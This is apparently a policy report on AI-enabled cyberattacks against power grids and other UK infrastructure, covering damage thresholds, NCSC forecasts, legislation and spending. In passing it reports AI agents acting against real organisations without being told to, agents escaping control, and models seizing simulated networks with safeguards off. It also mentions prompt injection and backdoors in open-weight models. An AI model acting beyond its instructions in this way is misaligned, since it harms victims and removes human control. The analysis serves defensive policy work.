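One reason is that the warning would come too late. An AI that let fairly unskilled people coordinate attacks on a hundred power companies would probably pose more serious risks in other fields, so its maker should already have acted. GovAI gives a different reason for the most capable states, which may already be able to carry out such an attack. It is unclear how much an AI that made the attack easier for them would add to the danger.

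GovAI suggests that $10 billion in damage may be a more useful threshold because attacks on that scale look qualitatively easier. At $143 per person per day, $10 billion is equivalent to 70 million person-days without power, such as 10 million people losing power for a week. This is still more than a thousand times the size of the Ukrainian blackout, but smaller than the 2003 blackout, which began with power lines touching trees and a fault in alarm software. An attacker aiming for that much damage might only have to start a cascade of failures, without keeping the power off afterwards.

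States may also find smaller attacks more attractive. In SaferAI's model of attacks on infrastructure, Murray and colleagues imagine a state that wants to be able to cause billions of dollars of damage during a crisis, but not so much that it "would trigger unequivocal retaliation". In their example, an attack on a large utility cuts off about a million customers. If real states think this way, the attacks that matter most for policy would cause damage closer to $10 billion than $100 billion.

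### Who could do it, and who would want to

The states most capable of a large attack have strong reasons not to launch one in peacetime. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, told Axios' *The Big One* that the United States would respond, possibly outside cyberspace as well. This restraint is much weaker in wartime. Russia was already in conflict with Ukraine when the 2015 blackout happened, and the United States was at war with Iran when hackers attacked American water systems in July 2026.

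Other groups have less to fear from retaliation. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that terrorists and other small groups may be more willing to attack infrastructure because it is harder to hold them to account. However, Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that cyberterrorists can be fairly well funded but have historically had little technical skill. Virginia Tech's Tech for Humanity Lab (2026) found that, in attacks on Ukrainian industrial systems, Russian state groups ran long, sophisticated campaigns, while pro-Russian groups outside the state attacked opportunistically and with limited skill.

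AI could break this pattern by making people with little to lose more capable. It has already begun to do so for single intrusions, but a national blackout also takes months of patience, a safe place to work from and control over many compromised sites. AI agents may eventually manage much of that. Before then, the same groups will be able to mount smaller attacks that still kill people. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official, told Axios that he worries about someone asking a model to identify vulnerable hospitals and then trying to knock them offline.

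AI could also weaken the fear of retaliation by making attacks harder to trace. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that stealthier attacks would make states more willing to strike, and that a victim might retaliate against the wrong country. If many groups can run the same AI agents, the victim also has more suspects.

AI can provide only limited secrecy. Within weeks of the October refrigeration attack, France blamed an Iranian unit, partly because of the servers the attackers used. An attacker can use AI to write unfamiliar code, but it still needs servers and has a motive that others can guess. A government that has just lost its power grid may also retaliate on strong suspicion. And a state that wants to force concessions usually has to let its victim know who is responsible. AI may make a state more confident that it can hide, but relying on that would be an enormous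 risk.

### Escalation that nobody intended

Deterrence doesn't prevent accidents. Most of the seven former officials and security experts Axios interviewed thought accidental escalation was at least as likely as a deliberate attack. Nakasone gave the example of a state that has broken into food or water systems, then loses control of an AI agent and causes an outage. This has become more plausible since AISI's test in July 2026, when agents acted against real organisations without being told to. Malware meant for one country can also do damage in many others, as NotPetya did without any AI.

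An accident of this kind is unlikely to black out a country by itself, because that would take many failures at the same time. The greater danger is that the victim may mistake it for a deliberate attack. If an American water system fails and investigators find Chinese software on its network, they may be unable to tell whether anyone ordered the failure. Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, worries about AI systems both carrying out attacks and detecting them. Leaders might trust an AI system's analysis of what happened and respond before anyone has checked it.

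### The warnings and the doubts

Some of the people who warn of a national attack expect it soon. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, told Axios that an attack on an unprecedented scale is assured, perhaps in one year or five. 72news.ru (2026), relaying another Axios report, says the hedge fund Bridgewater assumes, in managing its money, a one-in-three chance that an attack will disrupt the economy within a year. Neither source explains how Hayden or Bridgewater made the forecast, and an attack could disrupt the economy without cutting off anyone's electricity.

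*How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, by Andrew Faulhaber of the American think tank CSIS, describes a scenario in which power, banking, phones and flights all fail together in the United States in 2030. It is more useful as an account of how the country would respond than as evidence that the attack is likely. CISA is supposed to coordinate the response but has no clear authority to direct other parts of the government, and private companies own most of the infrastructure. Faulhaber wants a physical operations centre, because officials may not be able to rely on digital communications during the attack.

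Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, also expects a major attack, but on one sector or a few targets. He told Axios that it makes no sense for attackers to use up their best resources on everything at once. His argument applies to attackers with scarce resources. If AI makes it easier to find new flaws and break into more networks, attackers will have less reason to save those resources.

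Johansmeyer, who used to run a database of insured catastrophes, doubts most of the links between a cyberattack and social collapse. Of 873 state-linked cyber operations recorded between 2005 and 2023, only eight destroyed data or sabotaged systems in the energy sector, and none caused lasting disruption. He argues that victims can usually reverse the damage, so a state that wants to do serious harm is more likely to use bombs.

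He also uses hurricane blackouts to test the idea that people would riot. American insurance records going back to 1949 contain no civil unrest linked to a natural disaster, even after hurricanes that cut off power across large areas. New York had serious unrest during a 25-hour blackout in 1977, but not during a similar one in 1965. Existing grievances seem to matter more than the loss of power.

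This is good evidence against assuming that a blackout leads to riots, but weaker evidence about whether the blackout will happen. States may have caused little damage so far because they chose not to, and most of the record predates capable AI agents. It is also easier in some ways to recover from a hurricane than from a cyberattack, because forecasters give days of warning, crews can come from places the storm missed, and no attacker is trying to undo the repairs.

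Johansmeyer is particularly critical of a 2015 scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's of London, in which an attack leaves 93 million people without power and costs between $243 billion and more than $1 trillion. He notes that the 2003 blackout affected about 50 million people and cost less than $10 billion. His comparison doesn't account for how long the power is off. At the daily cost implied by GovAI's estimate, all 93 million people would have to lose power for about 18 days to reach even the lower Lloyd's figure. The scenario is therefore extreme mainly because the outage lasts so long, and the weakest point in any plan to cause a national blackout is keeping the power off while operators work to restore it.

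Besides manual operation, the structure of the grid can help with recovery. In *Weathering the Storm*, Stockton (2026) considers dividing a grid into islands that can run separately, so that a cascading failure in one doesn't reach the others. A grid with thousands of small generators and batteries also has fewer sites whose loss would be critical, though this helps less if the owners all buy the same control equipment.

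AI could help both attackers and defenders. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* argues that it could speed up detection, repair and recovery if governments and companies adopt it quickly. But *Tipping the Scales* (2025) argues that the best AI may be too expensive for defenders to use on all their systems, while attackers can concentrate on one part. Lohn reviewed nine established arguments for each side and concluded that the subject is too varied for a single answer about which side AI favours.

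Antena 3's *Atacurile cibernetice cu inteligență artificială au început deja* quotes Robert Lee, who runs Dragos, as saying that the situation is less bad than people like to imagine but worse than most people realise. He thinks defence is possible, but doesn't expect countries to do what it requires.

### Britain's single grid

Great Britain has one grid, separate from the one Northern Ireland shares with the Republic of Ireland. The mainland United States has three large ones. If Great Britain's grid failed completely, about 67 million people would lose power. GovAI's US scenario affects more people, but they make up less than a third of the population, so most of the country could still send crews and equipment. Great Britain would have to rely much more on what it had stored and on help from abroad.

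A smaller grid probably has fewer sites that attackers would need to disable, and the sudden loss of a power station disturbs it more. After a lightning strike in August 2019, Britain's grid lost a wind farm and a gas plant, and automatic systems contained the failure by cutting off about 1.1 million customers. Operators restored the supply within an hour, but the worst disruption was on the railways, where some trains stood still for much longer because they needed a technician to restart them.

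The UK Cabinet Office's *Cyber attack* describes a far worse planning scenario, in which an attack in winter shuts down the whole transmission system. Small pockets of customers would get intermittent power within a few hours, and much of the country would be reconnected to a basic "skeletal network" within a few days. Full restoration could take up to seven days, but restoring some critical services could take months if the attack had damaged equipment. Rural and northern areas might get power back first, because urban networks are more complex and because of where the power stations are.

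If an attack blacked out all of Great Britain and people were without power for three days on average, they would lose about 200 million person-days of power. At GovAI's daily cost per person, that would come to about $29 billion, or perhaps less because British incomes are lower. Such an attack might therefore fall well short of GovAI's $100 billion threshold, which is another reason to consider the lower one.

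The UK government's National Risk Register, updated in July 2026, rates the likelihood and impact of such emergencies. The table draws on the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

| Scenario | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| National power outage, from any cause | Low | Catastrophic |
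| Loss of drinking water, from any cause | 5–25% | Catastrophic |
| Cyberattack on water infrastructure | 5–25% | Moderate |
| Cyberattack on data centres | 5–25% | Moderate |
| Widespread digital outage | From 1% to over 25% | Moderate to catastrophic |

The Record reports that the 2023 edition of the register put the likelihood of a national power outage at 1–5%. The register doesn't publish a separate score for a cyberattack on the grid, because it averages the scores for several attacks on infrastructure. Harm rated "moderate" can include up to 200 deaths and costs of hundreds of millions of pounds.

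The likelihoods aren't directly comparable, because the government assesses attacks over two years and accidents over five. If the risk stayed constant, a 5–25% chance over two years would be a 12–51% chance over five. The percentages therefore understate how likely a serious cyberattack on British water systems is compared with the accidents in the register.

The government assesses malicious threats over the shorter period because they can change quickly. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) estimates their likelihood by weighing an attacker's intent and capability against the target's vulnerability. Of the three, AI is changing capability fastest. AI can also reduce vulnerability if the owners of old equipment find the money to repair or replace it.

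## What the UK government expects and how it is preparing

The National Risk Register gives likelihoods as percentages, whereas the NCSC uses phrases such as "highly likely". Each phrase stands for a range of percentages on the PHIA probability yardstick, a scale that British intelligence analysts share. The yardstick is named after the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the official in charge of analysts' standards.

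| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

"Realistic possibility" means slightly less than an even chance. Something the NCSC calls "unlikely" still has roughly a one-in-three chance of happening, so the NCSC isn't necessarily wrong if it does. The scale doesn't measure harm, and a highly likely event may cause very little.

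Summaries by other organisations often change a forecast's stated likelihood. For example, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on CNI by 2028, but techUK wrote "likely", which lowers the probability from 80–90% to 55–75%. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026) makes the same change to a different forecast.

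### The 2024 forecast

In January 2024, the NCSC judged in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* that AI would almost certainly increase the number and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. It also rated how much AI would help different attackers at each stage of an attack, on a scale from "minimal" through "moderate" and plain "uplift" to "significant".

| Stage | Most capable states | Other capable states and organised gangs | Novices |
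|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Deception and passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate |
| Moving between machines | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Stealing data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The NCSC was right that attackers would mostly use AI to improve existing methods. It was also broadly right about moving between machines, since only 6.5% of the accounts Anthropic banned had used AI for this. But within the two years, a state-sponsored group had Claude try stolen passwords on one machine after another in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign.

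The forecast that AI would help most with deception is harder to confirm. In Verizon's data, exploiting software flaws became a more common way for attackers to break in, while phishing did not. The data don't show what AI contributed.

The NCSC's biggest mistake was to expect that only attackers with expertise in AI, plenty of money and good data to train a model on could use AI for sophisticated attacks. But GTG-1002 and the criminal who extorted 17 organisations in 2025 used Claude, a commercial model. However, the NCSC had assumed that there would be no major breakthrough in AI during the period and said that this assumption needed regular review.

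The NCSC also wrote that a rise in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers were using AI effectively. Its counts are inconclusive, because the number of reports fell in the year to August 2025 and rose only partly back to its earlier level the following year. Such a rise would not be a very good test in any case, because attacks can increase for many reasons, such as a war.

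### The 2025 forecast

By May 2025 the NCSC was more concerned about software flaws than about deception. Its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* rates it highly likely that the most significant development will be AI that helps attackers find and exploit flaws, and almost certain that attackers will get better at exploiting known flaws in systems that nobody has updated. This change of emphasis fits Verizon's figures, although most of those breaches happened before May 2025.

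The NCSC still expected new flaws to be found mainly by skilled attackers who could adapt a model or build their own. This again underestimated commercial models. In 2026 a group that included two undergraduates used Claude to find more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

According to the same forecast, fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely" before 2027, and skilled people would need to stay involved. People did stay involved in the best-documented real intrusions, but AI has advanced much faster in tests. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, which has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route to the target. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in every run they completed, whereas its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

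AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results aren't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, but added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Models can now break into a fairly secure simulated network without a skilled person, but nobody has yet shown that they can do this to a real organisation whose staff are watching for intruders.

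### The forecasts to 2028

Richard Horne announced the NCSC's next forecast in a lecture at RUSI, a defence think tank, on 17 June 2026. The NCSC judged it highly likely that by 2028 attackers would use AI to exploit known weaknesses in ageing technology across Britain's critical national infrastructure, according to The Record's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure* (2026). Two months later, American agencies warned that attackers were using AI to write scripts for Siemens controllers with outdated software. The agencies reported no physical damage, but the NCSC had predicted only that attackers would exploit such weaknesses, so its forecast looks cautious, if anything.

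In November the NCSC published its annual review, *State of the Cyber Nation*, which included the forecast about ransomware. If "AI-powered malware" includes ordinary malware that a model helped to write, somebody may already have used it against British infrastructure without investigators being able to tell. Malware that queries a model while it runs would be a bigger step, and most known examples have been experimental.

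In the same review, the NCSC judges it highly likely that China, Russia and other states will "routinely use AI cyber" by 2028 to achieve their geopolitical goals, according to The Next Web.

Horne's most alarming statement is his warning, in The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. "Real prospect" isn't a term on the yardstick, so it has no percentage attached. The number of incidents that needed the NCSC's help had just fallen by about a fifth, so such a rise would be a sharp reversal.

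None of these forecasts depends on a new kind of attack. Horne said the expected rise was "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers could now exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a far larger scale. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) likewise judges that AI is highly likely to make attackers faster and more efficient but unlikely to change their basic goals. The main exception is attacks on AI systems. In 2025 the NCSC considered it almost certain that attackers would exploit these systems, including through prompt injection.

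Familiar methods can still be very dangerous when used on a larger scale. To cause a national blackout, attackers would have to break into many sites at once, and the cost of human labour has been a major obstacle to doing so. However, the NCSC's forecasts don't include a probability for such an attack.

### China, Russia and Iran

The NCSC calls China the most sophisticated and sustained cyber challenge to the UK. It judges it highly likely that China intends to use AI against British CNI and other strategic targets, and considers China the country best placed to do so. China may be prepositioning for a future conflict rather than planning an attack soon.

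Some outside evidence of Chinese capability comes from the security company CrowdStrike, which claims, according to ITPro, that a China-linked group called Vapor Panda used AI agents to support attacks on more than 200 organisations in 11 days. That is far more targets than GTG-1002 had, but the figure doesn't show how many of those organisations Vapor Panda broke into.

The NCSC describes Russia as "the most audacious" threat. Horne said Russia was making sustained attempts to get into British military networks. According to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, Russian attackers adapt and retrain open-weight models for intelligence work instead of building models from scratch. This partly supports the NCSC's older view that skilled attackers would train their own tools, though they can start with a model someone else paid to develop.

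The review also covers the December 2025 attack on Poland's energy sites. The UK and the EU have blamed the FSB's Centre 16, which supports CERT Polska's attribution over ESET's. The Next Web reports that the NCSC estimated 500,000 people could have lost power if the attack had succeeded. About as many customers got heat from the plant where security software stopped the attack, so the estimate may refer to heating rather than electricity.

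The NCSC uses Iran-linked groups as its example of large-scale, indiscriminate disruption, and the refrigeration attacks of autumn 2026 fit that description. All three governments have repeatedly denied similar accusations.

Horne counted more than 200 incidents affecting CNI and its suppliers "Between June last year and this May", as quoted in Newswav's *UK infrastructure being targeted by hostile states GCHQ cyber chief warns*. He linked about 75% of them to states, which comes to roughly 150 state-linked incidents in a year, or about 12 a month. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) instead places all the incidents between January and May 2026 and links them all to hostile states, which would mean 40 a month.

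The correct figure is still high. The NCSC helped with 337 incidents in the year to August 2026, a period that overlaps with Horne's by nine months. If it counted incidents the same way both times, more than half of those it handled probably involved infrastructure or its suppliers. Horne said his staff regularly found and stopped breaches "before their intent becomes clear", so the intruders' aims may be unknown in many cases.

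### Old systems in the public sector

The NCSC expects attackers to use AI against old technology, and the British government has a lot of it. The government's Cyber Action Plan of January 2026 put old systems at about 28% of government technology, the same share as in the 2024 estimate for the public sector. That figure doesn't cover the privately owned companies that run much of the country's power, water and communications.

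The government says it has set priorities for replacing these systems in 2026. AI can help by explaining old code or rewriting it in a modern language, but experts consulted by POST warned that it can't modernise systems by itself and that errors could cause serious harm. For example, a benefits system may rely on rules that nobody wrote down. If an AI rewrites the code and gets one of those rules wrong, people may not receive their payments.

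A public body can't follow the NCSC's advice to take an old system offline if that system is the only one that can pay its staff. Until the body can replace the system, it can separate the system from other networks and limit who can log in. These measures make an attack harder but don't repair the flaws.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

For private infrastructure, the government's main tool is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would update regulations from 2018 that cover health, energy, drinking water, transport and digital infrastructure, as well as some online services. Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School* (2026) lists the main additions:

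- medium and large managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT
- data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if they serve only their owner
- companies that can remotely control at least 300 megawatts of demand from household appliances
- "critical suppliers" that regulators choose because a disruption to them could seriously affect the economy or daily life

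The rule on household appliances addresses the fairly new danger that someone could disturb the grid without breaking into a power station, by switching many appliances on or off at once. A typical home charger for an electric car draws about 7 kilowatts, so about 43,000 of them draw 300 megawatts. In one of Anthropic's cases from 2026, attackers claimed they could control the current in an energy company's home chargers.

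*Building a resilient nation*, a summary of the Bill by the consultant Felix, says organisations would have to report an incident within 24 hours and send a full report within 72. The maximum fine would be £17 million or 4% of global turnover. Quick reports could help the NCSC warn others about an attack, but attackers can start exploiting a flaw within an hour of its announcement, well before the first report is due.

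The Bill has changed considerably in Parliament. Woollacott (2026) reports in *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience* that the government was considering a ban on buying from risky suppliers. Such a ban would do little about equipment already in place unless owners also had to remove it. On 19 October the government proposed an amendment to help it understand how AI-related security incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The amendment could improve the poor data on attackers' use of AI, although victims often can't tell whether an attacker used it.

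The government introduced the Bill on 12 November 2025. By late September 2026 it had reached report stage in the House of Lords, where members debate further amendments, according to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. It was still before Parliament in early November, when techUK was lobbying over it and waiting for consultations on the detailed rules. Those rules will set many of the duties, so companies may have little time to comply before 2028.

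Even then, the Bill will leave large gaps. Food is one of the 13 CNI sectors but isn't among the sectors that Mondaq lists, so the Bill would probably place no duties on supermarkets whose freezers failed in an attack like the French one. Carmakers aren't on the list either, although the attack on Jaguar Land Rover was one of the most expensive in British history. Central government is also missing, so the Bill would do little about the old systems in government departments. None of the additions seems aimed at small generators like the one that went offline in July 2026.

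### The Cyber Shield and other spending

In October 2026 the government announced about £314 million for AI and cybersecurity. The amounts in the table come from Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*.

| Measure | Money | Purpose | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Shield, first phase | £60m | Automated defence on a national scale | It will take years to build |
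| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre | £70m | Find vulnerabilities in infrastructure and the wider economy | Owners still have to repair them |
| AISI | £120m | More money for the institute that tests frontier models | Tests don't stop attackers from using a model |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | Monitor and respond to uncontrolled AI agents | Criminals' agents are often under their control |
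| Public-sector defences | £24m | Protect public bodies with advanced AI | Old systems stay in use |

The Cyber Shield is a five-year programme in which the NCSC will supply the central platform and data, and companies will build defensive tools that use them. In principle, if one company discovers that a gang is attacking from a particular server, automated tools could block that server for everyone else within minutes. This would make it harder to repeat one attack at hundreds of sites. It would help less against an intruder who logs in from an ordinary address with a stolen password.

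The first £60 million includes £25 million for a fund to support British companies working on AI and security. But techUK, whose members would build many of the tools, was still asking in November how they could take part. A five-year programme that began in 2026 will also finish well after 2028.

The NERV Centre could be useful sooner if it finds industrial controllers that anyone can reach from the internet, since attackers got in through such controllers in most of the physical attacks of 2026. It may miss some, because ordinary scans don't always detect controllers connected through mobile modems. Its warnings will also help only if owners act on them. After the PHP flaws became public, the NCSC sent 110,000 notifications and alerts to British organisations, each of which then had to get the patch installed.

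The government has already used frontier models to find hundreds of possible flaws in its own code, in what techUK calls Project DROMOS. Checking and repairing them took much more effort than finding them. The new centre may have the same problem on a national scale, with less power to fix what it finds, because it can't change the software in a water company's pump the way a government team can change its own code.

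The government is cutting the price of Cyber Essentials, a certificate for basic security, by 75% for small and medium-sized businesses, to between £80 and £125 plus VAT. More than 230 businesses have signed a pledge that lets them refer smaller suppliers for free certification. If one of the food wholesaler's customers had signed, it might be able to refer the wholesaler. These schemes are voluntary, as is the government's Code of Practice for AI security, so they will probably appeal most to companies that already care about security.

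The £314 million is about a sixth of the estimated £1.9 billion cost of the Jaguar Land Rover attack. This comparison doesn't show whether the funding is enough, because a small sum spent on taking controllers off the internet could prevent a lot of damage. Almost all the money is for finding weaknesses and stopping attacks, which is a more serious problem than the amount. None of the five measures is mainly about recovery, such as buying spare equipment or training staff to run a plant by hand, though these often determine how long an outage lasts.

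### Whether Britain needs its own models

Much of the UK's plan relies on AI that other countries control. The best closed models are American, and many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Anthropic chose which organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview, and later temporarily suspended access to two newer models. If a similar suspension happened during a serious attack, British defenders could lose their best tools. An American government might also want to prioritise its own infrastructure.

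In 2025 the NCSC wrote that keeping up with frontier AI would almost certainly be critical to cyber resilience for the next decade. It saw only a remote chance that everyone would have access to AI for defence by 2027. These judgements make reliable access to frontier AI important, but they don't show that Britain has to build its own models.

POST reports that the government has given UK Sovereign AI £500 million to invest in British AI projects, with early-stage investments of up to £20 million each. These investments may help to create useful security companies, but £20 million is far too little to train a model that competes with the best American ones. A model a year behind those would give defenders independence, but it would miss flaws that attackers could find.

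A domestic model might not be fully independent either. American companies have about two thirds of the European cloud market, so a British model could run on an American company's computers. Some commentators want a "sovereign cloud" that keeps data in the UK and under British law. This would also make it safer to let any model, British or foreign, examine sensitive code.

Open-weight models offer a cheaper alternative, and no foreign supplier could withdraw a copy that Britain kept on its own computers. POST also describes smaller models that run on local devices, which could help a power station respond to an attack even if it lost its outside connection. These smaller models are less capable than those in large data centres.

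The main drawbacks of open-weight models are that they lag the leading models by roughly four to seven months and that hidden backdoors are difficult to rule out. The lag matters less when defending against criminals who rely on the same downloaded models than against a state that has better ones. AISI could at least look for backdoors and other problems before an emergency.

For now, Britain's defences would probably gain more from people who can check and repair flaws than from a national frontier model, because foreign models already find possible flaws faster than staff can deal with them. Britain would still be wise to negotiate guaranteed access to American models in an emergency and keep a tested open-weight model ready in case that access fails.
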